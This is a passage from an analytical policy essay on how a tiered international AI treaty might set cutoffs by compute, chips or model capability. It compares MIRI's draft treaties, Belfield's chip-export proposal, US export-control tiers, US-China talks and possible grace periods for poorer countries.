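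The parties could keep lowering the line, but they would have to agree each time, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips. A 10^24 run needs only about 320 H100s for 90 days. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, those chips would cost about $10 million. Meanwhile, the leading developers' training runs would move further above the line. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued for 27 months, the largest runs would grow about 37-fold, and a 10^25 run would no longer be good evidence that a developer was at the frontier.

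All these rates are estimated from little data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes one common method, which is to find models that reach a given capability with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a line through as few as three of them. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models tuned to do well on benchmarks make progress look faster than it is.

The decay might also slow under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that much of the measured gain comes from growing compute budgets, because some improvements work better in larger runs. Epoch AI reports that in one of the paper's comparisons, a modern design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one in a very small run, and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger. If that pattern holds, outsiders confined to small runs would gain less than the table implies.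 But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, ten million times below the line in question. Latecomers can also save compute by training a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute. I doubt a treaty's drafters could predict the rate of decay within a factor of two.

### Test scores and released models

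Outsiders can at least measure what a public model can do, usually with a benchmark, which is a standard set of questions or tasks. But developers can tune a model to the questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared open-weight models with the best closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The open models were 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. A treaty body would therefore have to write its own questions and keep them secret from governments whose status depended on the results.

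Benchmarks also become less useful for telling models apart as models reach the top scores. To compare models from different years, SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* had to rescale the scores so that the best model of each era got 100. A score that only one country's models could reach when the agreement was signed might be common two years later.

AI capabilities already spread quickly from closed to open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its score of 337 equalled that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed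 model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Other measures give similar gaps. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months based on the length of tasks models can complete. The gap has not steadily narrowed. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lead could be longer.

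Even so, nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than AI capabilities do. China first tested a nuclear weapon 19 years after the United States did. The NPT was signed almost three years after the first American draft. If an AI treaty took that long, open-weight models would probably overtake the best models available at the time of its first draft well before anyone signed it.

### Owning chips and making them

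Chips cross borders, so they leave records. Epoch AI uses customs data to estimate where they go, which is feasible because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

The Chinese figure is the least reliable. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese computing systems as lower bounds because much of the country's infrastructure is opaque. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. China would have a reason to declare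 its smuggled chips if status depended on owning chips, but it would have a reason to hide them if the treaty then limited how many chips each country could run.

It is also unclear which chips count as a country's own. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so ownership identifies five firms more clearly than any group of states. Most frontier developers rent the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power abroad, and Epoch AI leaves that out of its smuggling estimate. Epoch AI also finds that even government-backed "sovereign AI" projects mostly belong to companies.

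Counting by location has the opposite fault, because a country may host a data centre that a foreign company owns and a third country's developers use. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, only one of which involves activity in Switzerland. Vietnam's companies hold one position and its territory hosts four. Neither a company's nationality nor the location of its activity is enough to show that a government has control.

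A cutoff set at a fixed number of chips would also become outdated. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. A cutoff set as a share of the world total would stay useful for longer, but it would let the exporting country influence who qualifies. Washington could move China above or below the cutoff by granting or refusing export licences. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

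The ability to make chips changes much more slowly. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Huawei is China's main alternative to Nvidia, and Epoch AI expects it to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips will probably remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Chip factories are visible in satellite images, and a government cannot fake a working one for long.

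This is the best of the five markers by those standards, but the countries it would admit make an awkward group. Taiwan would have the strongest claim, but China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that gave Taiwan the status of a founding state. The United States designs the leading chips but depends on TSMC to make them. Specialised memory and the most advanced chip-making machines come from a handful of suppliers in other countries. If the rule required a country to make leading chips alone, perhaps no country would qualify.

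### Who would qualify in December 2026

| Rule | Who would qualify | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 | United States, and China by a hair | A small error in the Chinese estimate |
| At least 15% of it | United States | Counting chips instead of computing power |
| A public model that scores at least 320 on Raschka's index | United States and China | The score of a model from a third country, such as Mistral's Large 4 |
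| A public model that scores at least 340 | United States | A closed Chinese model better than Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| A home-grown model with public weights | United States, China, France, Switzerland and others | How capable the model has to be |

Whether China would qualify depends on details that negotiators could dispute at length. Its share by number of chips is about 18%, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, but many of those chips are weaker models. Raising the required score from 320 to 340, a difference of roughly three months of progress, would exclude China.

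The NPT's drafters had much more room to choose a cutoff date, because any date within a span of nearly three years would have given the same five nuclear-weapon states. An AI treaty without China would leave out the world's second-largest AI power, so negotiators would probably decide on the members first and then look for a number that fitted them. Naming the members in the treaty would be simpler and more candid.

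Switzerland's case is unusual because a public consortium trained its model on public supercomputers, as Mozilla describes. In almost every other country, the qualifying achievement would belong to a company, which, unlike a state with a record of nuclear tests such as France, could move, merge or sell what qualified it abroad.

### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

A company that sells access to a closed model can switch it off. Once a company releases the weights, everyone who downloads them has a complete working copy, which remains even if the original web page is taken down. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. He considers it an unsolved problem to prove that a developer has deleted even an unreleased model, because training spreads copies across many chips.

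Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold a one-terabyte model. To stop people using Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ergo or Large 4, governments would have to find and monitor groups of chips this small around the world.

A cutoff could therefore limit new training but do little about the use of models already released. Scher and colleagues accept this and would let people keep using existing models. If a freeze had begun on 3 December 2026, countries outside the club would have kept capabilities about three months behind the best public closed model. The founders' privilege would have been that lead and whatever they were still allowed to build.

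The released models would also improve beyond that level. Users can train them further on new material, use their output to train other models, or let them work longer on each problem, which often improves the answer. A freeze would slow all this to the extent that it restricted chips, but people could do some of it on hardware too small for inspectors to notice.

Later releases would also raise the level from which any freeze began. *Open Language Models* (Lambert 2026) lists ten major open-weight releases between January 2025 and August 2026, nine from Chinese companies and one from OpenAI. Chinese developers would therefore give up more than American ones under an agreement to stop releasing weights, and Beijing might reasonably ask for something in return.

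### Whether the window is closing

Barnett, who works at MIRI, argues that governments are losing the ability to restrain AI and should act early. Chips are spreading through smuggling and legal sales, and researchers keep publishing methods for training a model across several small sites. Some of these changes are almost impossible to reverse, and he sees no reliable way to recognise the point of no return before passing it.

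The chip data seem at first to contradict Barnett. America's share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何, and the five big American owners raised their share of the world total from 63% to 71% in under two years. Huawei's output remains small. A few companies and factories still control the supply, and Barnett himself calls that concentration an asset for governments.

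Smaller countries can fall further behind the United States in computing power and still get much closer to training a dangerous model, because the world total is growing so fast. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, growing 3.3-fold a year. Suppose a group of smaller countries held 10% of that, or 1.7 million. If their share halved over the next year while the total kept growing at the same rate, they would hold 2.8 million, and they would need less compute to reach a given capability.

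Governments could probably still base an agreement on the supply of new chips for the rest of this decade, as long as Huawei stays as far behind as Epoch AI expects and no cheaper way of making chips appears. They have much less time to reserve a particular level of capability for a few countries. Open-weight models have recently matched new closed ones within about two to six months, after which a cutoff could no longer keep that capability exclusive.

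## Who holds privileges in drafted AI agreements

The privileges in the best-known drafts of an AI agreement are mostly powers over the agreement itself, such as a seat on the council that sets the limits, or control of the chips that other countries need. The NPT's cutoff exempts the states that were already ahead, but none of these drafts does so.

### Equal limits, with two governments in charge

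The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. It limits training by the compute used, and the limits are the same for every party:

- Developers may not train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- They may not put more than 10^23 FLOP of further training into a model that existed before the agreement.
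- They need approval and monitoring for any training run above 10^22 FLOP.
- They need no permission for smaller runs.

On paper this is nearly the reverse of the NPT, because the leading countries would give up the most. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead under the agreement.

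The agreement is unequal in who governs it. The United States and China are initially the only members of its Executive Council, which decides everything by consensus and appoints the head of the technical body that runs inspections. Either country can veto that body's proposals.

A French company that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would have to show the technical body its code and data, then get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, either of whom could refuse. An American company would also need a Chinese inspector's approval, but its own government would have an inspector there. France would have the same duties as the United States but no say in how anyone applied them.

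The other parties would have even less formal power than non-nuclear states do under the NPT. Non-nuclear states can vote on NPT amendments, but an amendment to this agreement takes effect once the Council agrees. The other parties may recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years. The Council's members do, however, pay the whole regular budget.

Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement can adapt faster if few governments have to approve a change, and that no AI agreement would work without both the United States and China. This is a good reason to give each of them a veto, but a weaker reason to give no other country a vote. The draft allows the Council to grow, though MIRI's *Summary* describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the two countries. Both would have to agree to admit a third member, which would then have its own veto.

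Taiwan might not be a party to the agreement, despite its chip factories. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound and accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear sites through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

The consensus rule makes the limits hard to loosen, which Scher and colleagues count as a strength, but it also makes them hard to tighten. A fixed compute limit becomes looser in effect as training methods improve, so a founder that wanted looser limits could get them by blocking every proposal to lower them. The draft tries to slow this loosening by restricting research on better algorithms. The head of the technical body can also change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it.

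### Models that already exist

The draft lets people keep using models that predate the agreement, however large. This includes closed models, whose owners could switch them off.

Existing models would therefore have a kind of grandfathering cutoff, even though states do not. According to MIRI's summary, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025. A company that owned one could keep selling access to it, while a newcomer could use no more than 10^24 FLOP to train a rival. The owner could not improve its model much either, since further training of a 10^26 FLOP model, for example, would be limited to a thousandth of that amount. Still, American companies own the best closed models, so the freeze would preserve much of their lead over countries that had not yet built one.

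The cutoff for models is the day the agreement enters into force, so companies would have good reason to finish their largest training runs before then. Negotiators could use a past date instead, as the NPT does, for example by banning the use of closed models trained after the talks began. Inspectors would then have to establish when a company trained each model.

### A council of fifteen

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the same plan, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The earlier draft sets the same compute limits but has a much broader governing council. Its 15 members include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The other parties elect the remaining ten for two-year terms, with seats spread fairly among the world's regions.

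No council member has a veto, and most decisions need a simple majority. Two-thirds of the votes are needed only to appoint or remove the agency's head or to allow exceptions to the training rules, for example for medical AI. If all 15 members vote, eight can pass an ordinary measure and ten can approve an exception, so the ten elected members could outvote the five permanent ones on either.

For example, if the agency's head made an emergency cut in the training limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, the cut would last thirty days under both drafts. It would then lapse under the November agreement if either the United States or China objected, but under the book's treaty eight other governments could keep it in place even if both objected.

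Each party also has one vote in a yearly conference that sets general policy and adopts the budget. Ordinary members would have more privacy. The agency could share information about a declared training run with other governments only if it found a violation, whereas under the November agreement, the technical body passes such information to Washington and Beijing.

The five permanent seats are still a lasting privilege, and they go to the same five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Britain, France and Russia would be guaranteed seats, although the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power. The Netherlands would have to win election to a seat, although ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines. The permanent seats would be very hard to remove, because a single party can block any amendment to the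 main text.

This version would probably seem fairer to most governments, but the United States and China would be less likely to sign it, because a majority of other countries could change the rules for either country's most valuable industry. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft acknowledges that its authors are not policymakers and have little knowledge of international law.

### What both drafts would take from outsiders

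Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to countries that stayed out. They would also need permission to sell those countries other advanced chips, including many that have nothing to do with AI. Scher and colleagues would let non-members keep renting computing power in members' monitored data centres, but mention that members could stop this too.

This is a much stronger inducement than the Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with non-parties, at least while a few companies supply nearly everyone. The inducement depends on China being a member, since China could otherwise sell its own chips to countries outside the agreement.

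Both drafts also permit "Protective Actions" against any country trying to build superintelligence. These range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. Members promise not to treat a measured action of this kind as aggression. A country that never joined has made no such promise and would have good legal grounds to call a strike on its territory an illegal use of force.

To leave, a member must give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT, and in that time it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues wrote this rule with North Korea in mind. It might work against a small country, but it is hard to see who would make the United States or China comply.

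### Chips in exchange for safeguards

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a club that countries would join by regulating AI well. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and check whether governments enforced them. Under a linked Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that failed the check.

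Belfield calls this an NPT for AI, but unlike under the NPT, no country's status would depend on what it had done by a certain date. A country that failed to qualify for membership could put its laws in order and apply again. Members could keep training frontier models, subject to safety tests and reports to their governments.

The countries that make the chips would hold the real power. Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and argues that the agreement needs only these countries to work. Many steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country could not avoid the rule for long by stockpiling them.

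Belfield would build the system up in stages:

1. Chip companies record every sale of an advanced AI chip in a shared register. Reports from six companies would be enough to start it.
2. Auditors check the register against the chips in data centres.
3. Manufacturers add features to the chips that reveal their location or let a supplier disable them.
4. Exporters refuse large orders from countries outside the system.

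He acknowledges that critics could call the result unfair for the same reasons they criticize the NPT. He expects Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates especially to resent losing access to chips, since they buy many and, when he wrote, had no effective rules for frontier AI. He thinks the agency is more likely to start as a group of US allies without China. China's rivals would then judge whether it had met the standard, and politics could delay its application, as it has delayed Canada's under the Antarctic Treaty.

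Belfield answers that China would still be better off than under American export controls, which offered it no way to regain access by changing its behavior. That was a fair point in 2024. He also judged smuggling to be relatively insignificant, which looks too optimistic given Epoch AI's later estimate for China. A country that can get many of its chips from smugglers has less reason to submit to inspection.

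Another of his proposals would create a higher tier inside the club. The United States and its allies would run a joint public-private project to train frontier models and eventually fold the remaining projects into it. Other countries could meet every safety standard and buy chips, but the most capable models would belong to the partnership.

The idea of judging countries by their regulation is a little older. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an international body that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies. Countries would not import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, or export chips and other AI inputs to them. Similarly, governments can keep out another country's airlines if its aviation safety oversight is poor. The proposal excluded military AI, so certification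 would not have affected the advantage held by countries with the strongest armed forces.

### A partnership of the countries in between

Under the drafts so far, most countries must either accept rules made elsewhere or go without chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) suggests that countries outside the leading two, which it calls "bridge powers", build frontier models together. The University of Oxford's AI governance initiative published the plan, and the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio is one of its authors.

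The blueprint argues that if a country relies on American or Chinese models, the supplier could cut off access, copy its data or withhold the best versions, but that a country without those models could fall behind economically and militarily. Few countries can escape this dilemma alone, because the blueprint projects that the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028 and the computers for it more than $20 billion.

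The founding members would pool computing power, researchers and data. They would decide whether to license the finished models, release them openly or run them centrally for members. Other countries could take part more loosely, for instance as research partners. A member might get rights in proportion to its contribution, so a poor country could easily end up in a lower tier, even though the project's purpose is to avoid dependence.

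The partnership would also depend on the United States, the country it was trying to be independent of. In the data the blueprint uses, the other G7 countries had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in October 2025, while the United States had 1,079,000. The European Union plans five sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each, which would change those figures considerably, but Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the plan assumes continued access to chips sold mostly by American companies. The US government could limit the project by refusing export licences.

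The argument that the partnership would strengthen its members' bargaining position is more convincing. A group with its own near-frontier model would be harder to ignore if the United States and China began writing rules for everyone. But the partnership would be illegal under the November agreement unless it got a special exception or finished its model in time, so governments that took both plans seriously would have a strong reason to hurry.

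| Proposal | Who may train frontier models | Who decides | How others gain a say | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Nobody, apart from approved exceptions | The United States and China, by consensus | Both founders must agree to add a council member | AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| The treaty published with the book | Nobody, apart from approved exceptions | A council of 15, mostly by simple majority | Every party votes in the conference and can stand for election | AI chips and the equipment to make them |
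| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Developers in countries that meet the standards | The agency and the countries that export chips | A country meets the standards and joins the agency | Large orders of the newest AI chips |
| Abecassis and colleagues | The partnership, which does not restrict anyone else | The founding members | Countries join as founders, or later on terms the founders set | Guaranteed access to the joint models |

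### America's three classes of country

The US government has come closest to putting such tiers into practice, though through its own regulation rather than a treaty. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued a rule that sorted the world's buyers of advanced AI chips into three classes.

| Class | Examples | Access to American AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Eighteen close partners | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
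| Most other countries | India, Poland, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates | A standard cap of about 50,000 H100s per country up to the end of 2027 |
| Countries under a US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran | Almost none |

A country in the middle tier could double its cap by signing a technology security agreement with the United States. Companies could get more by meeting security standards, and small orders did not count towards the cap. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but not those of open-weight models.

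The middle class included many countries that thought of themselves as American allies. Ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top class, although the EU is a single market. Poland, a NATO member, objected publicly. The United States wrote the list alone, so the countries on it had no vote and nobody to appeal to.

The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. This is unusually direct evidence that a lower tier can cause diplomatic trouble, though chip companies had lobbied hard against the rule and the new administration had other reasons to drop its predecessor's policy.

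Washington replaced the three classes with individual deals. That same month President Trump announced AI partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed one company in each country to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. That many chips have more computing power than the old standard cap allowed for a whole country. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

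The United States changed its policy towards China again in November 2026, tightening its limits on AI chip exports to the country just before Trump met President Xi Jinping, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new limits could strain relations.

Individual deals avoid insulting countries with a published list, and they let Washington ask each buyer for something different. But they give buyers much less certainty, because access depends on the next negotiation. Under the old rule, a country in the middle tier knew its cap and how it could raise it.

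### What the United States and China have agreed

No AI treaty with tiers of membership exists. Talks between the two governments that would run the November agreement have moved fairly quickly since September 2026 but have produced no limits on AI development.

On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Chip export controls were not part of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later and agreed to set up the channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he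 was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

Bessent announced a broader dialogue on 10 November. The two sides would share methods for testing advanced models as well as run the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance reported that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump,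 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Some of this resembles the early steps of a six-stage path that Scher and colleagues sketched as one way to reach their agreement. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration on responsible AI and rule out certain uses. In the second, they open secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about very large training runs in advance, and exchange confidential lists of data centres once a year. The two governments have agreed to the channel but have not announced advance notice of training runs or an exchange of lists. Negotiations on limits begin only in the third stage.

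The resemblance is weak evidence that a treaty is coming. Rivals often set up hotlines without limiting their weapons, and the chip dispute remains outside the talks. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He might still accept a deal with China alone, but it would not bind other countries or give them a part in writing it.

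## Which AI duties could be delayed, and what excluded states would ask

Both of MIRI's draft treaties would hold every party to the same training limits. An agreement could instead copy the Montreal Protocol and give poorer countries extra time. The main argument against doing so starts from how AI might cause harm:

1. A delay does little damage if harm adds up across many users and the countries with extra time cause only a small part of it.
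2. CFCs met that condition.
3. A sufficiently capable AI system could cause a catastrophe by itself.
4. A state that trained such a system during its grace period could therefore cause the disaster that the agreement was meant to prevent, however well the other parties behaved.
5. A limit on training must therefore bind every state from the same day.

The first two premises are probably true. If small users account for a tenth of the world's CFC use, letting them continue for ten more years adds as much CFC as one more year of use by the whole world. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes ozone loss as slow and roughly linear, and AI development as fast and exponential.

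The third premise is much more contested. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that one incautious project outside an agreement could cancel out the restraint of all the agreement's members. Whether this is right depends on how likely such a project is to cause a catastrophe. The table below gives the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years, assuming that projects above the danger line fail independently.

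| Yearly chance that a project causes a catastrophe | One project continues | Ten projects continue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

If each project has a 50% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, stopping nine projects out of ten achieves almost nothing, so even one state's delay would defeat the agreement's purpose. If the chance is 0.01%, the risks add up much as tonnes of CFCs do, and stopping nine projects removes about nine-tenths of the total. MIRI's researchers think the true chance is high. Someone who thinks it is low could still refuse any delay, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing most of humanity is a large risk to accept for fairness.

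### Harms that do add up

Most of the harm that AI has done so far has come from many separate incidents rather than a single disastrous system. Finke cites the AI Risk Repository, a database that recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. The harm from fraud, harassment and accidents accumulates, as ozone damage does. If Kenya started licensing AI products three years after Germany did, more people would probably be cheated or hurt in the meantime, some of them abroad, but Germany's rules would still protect people in Germany.

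Extra time to accept a training limit would help only states that could exceed the limit, and giving those states extra time would be dangerous. States with hardly any AI chips pose little risk of training a dangerous model, so a delay for them might be harmless, but they would gain nothing from it.

The lower the limit, the fewer such states there are. MIRI's drafts set it at 10^24 FLOP. Under the assumptions used earlier for the H100 chip, a training run of that size needs only about 80 chips running for a year, and a single university could own that many. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 8,000.

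### Which duties could start later

**Training limits** should start everywhere at once if the third premise is even roughly right. A delay would also attract companies. A developer that could not train a model in California could rent a data centre in a country with a ten-year delay, and that country would then be far more dangerous than one would expect from its own AI industry.

**Chip registration** has to start early for large clusters, since inspectors can't check a training limit without knowing where the chips are. An importing country would have little to do if manufacturers recorded each sale, as Belfield proposed. Finding the older chips spread across its companies and universities would take more work, so its government could have a few years to finish.

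**Inspection** could depend on how much there is to inspect, as nuclear inspection already does. A country with little or no nuclear material can sign a "small quantities protocol" with the IAEA, which suspends most inspection procedures until the country acquires more. The agency tightened the terms in 2005 because the original ones made it hard to check whether a country had as little as it claimed. An AI agreement could postpone routine visits to countries without large data centres, as long as inspectors could still go there if they suspected something.

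Only some **incident reporting** could be delayed. A warning that a model has escaped its developer's control could be useless if it comes late, and giving it takes only a telephone call. Collecting reliable yearly figures on fraud or medical errors takes trained staff and can wait. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, France involved five countries outside the leading two (India, Brazil, Kenya, Egypt and South Korea) in summit discussions in 2026 that covered incident sharing.

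The deadline for meeting **security standards** should depend on what a site holds. Thieves could copy the weights of a dangerous model from a single badly guarded data centre, so any site that stores such weights needs strong protection from the first day, whether it is in Texas or Nairobi. A data centre that runs a bank's customer service could have longer to comply.

Domestic licensing is the best candidate for a delay. It needs a law, a regulator and people who can test AI systems, and many countries have none of these. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in July 2026 that Global South countries generally lacked capacity in technical assessment, safety audits and standard-setting (王 and 陈, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*).

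The following schedule illustrates a hypothetical agreement that takes effect on 1 January 2028 and gives extra time to countries whose data centres hold the equivalent of fewer than 100,000 H100s.

| Duty | Countries with 100,000 or more | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the training limit | 2028 | 2028 |
| Register large chip clusters | 2028 | 2028 |
| Register smaller clusters | 2029 | 2031 |
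| Admit inspectors when there is a specific suspicion | 2028 | 2028 |
| Accept routine inspections | 2028 | 2030 |
| Warn others of serious incidents | 2028 | 2028 |
| Publish full yearly incident figures | 2029 | 2032 |
| Secure sites that hold frontier models | 2028 | 2028 |
| Secure other data centres | 2029 | 2032 |
| License high-risk AI products | 2029 | 2033 |

A country with one data centre of 2,000 H100s would register it and obey the training limit from the first day, because it could otherwise do a 10^24 FLOP training run there in about two weeks. But it would not need a licensing law for AI hiring tools until 2033.

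Graduation could be automatic. A country that reached 100,000 H100s would have a year to catch up with the earlier dates, even if it said it wasn't ready. Companies from the first group would have to follow their home country's dates wherever they operated, which would remove much of their reason to move to countries with later dates. The threshold would still give governments a reason to under-report their chips, so registration has to come before most of the delays.

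### How the European Union treats older models

The EU's AI Act contains several delays of this sort, though they apply to products rather than countries. Its duties for general-purpose models, which include large language models, began on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The developer of a model released on 1 August 2025 therefore got two years to comply, while the developer of one released on 3 August had to comply immediately, although the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026.

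The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that developers covered by the grace period need not retrain an old model where that is not feasible, but must disclose and justify any missing information. The EU probably gave up little by allowing this, since companies replace their best models so often that few of the older ones will still matter in 2027. Developers also seem to have gained little. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late to qualify.

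In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act but kept the 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of those rules now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standards only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the changes were largely cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

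The postponement also widened a true grandfathering exemption. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start must comply only if their design later changes significantly. A private employer could buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it indefinitely without the tool meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The amendment was much stricter for programs that generate text, pictures or sound. Those released before August 2026 have only until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial.

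None of these concessions covers the Act's outright bans, so a system that manipulates people in a prohibited way is illegal however old it is. The EU has delayed documentation, testing and labelling without exempting old systems from its bans, which is roughly the division that the argument about single disasters supports. But if the EU, with 27 governments and a large civil service, could not get its standards ready on time, poorer countries would probably need more than the five years that the illustrative schedule allows for licensing.

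### What other countries have asked for

Countries outside the leading two have asked more for access and funding than for extra time. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that governing AI also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money were scarcest. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said in July 2025 that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion African AI fund.

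The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, compares governments' statements there. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules grounded in human rights. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 mostly developing countries that includes India, Brazil and most of Africa, did not mention human rights. Governments also said little about where states should deal with dangers to peace and security. The recurring theme was universal access to AI and the ability to govern it.

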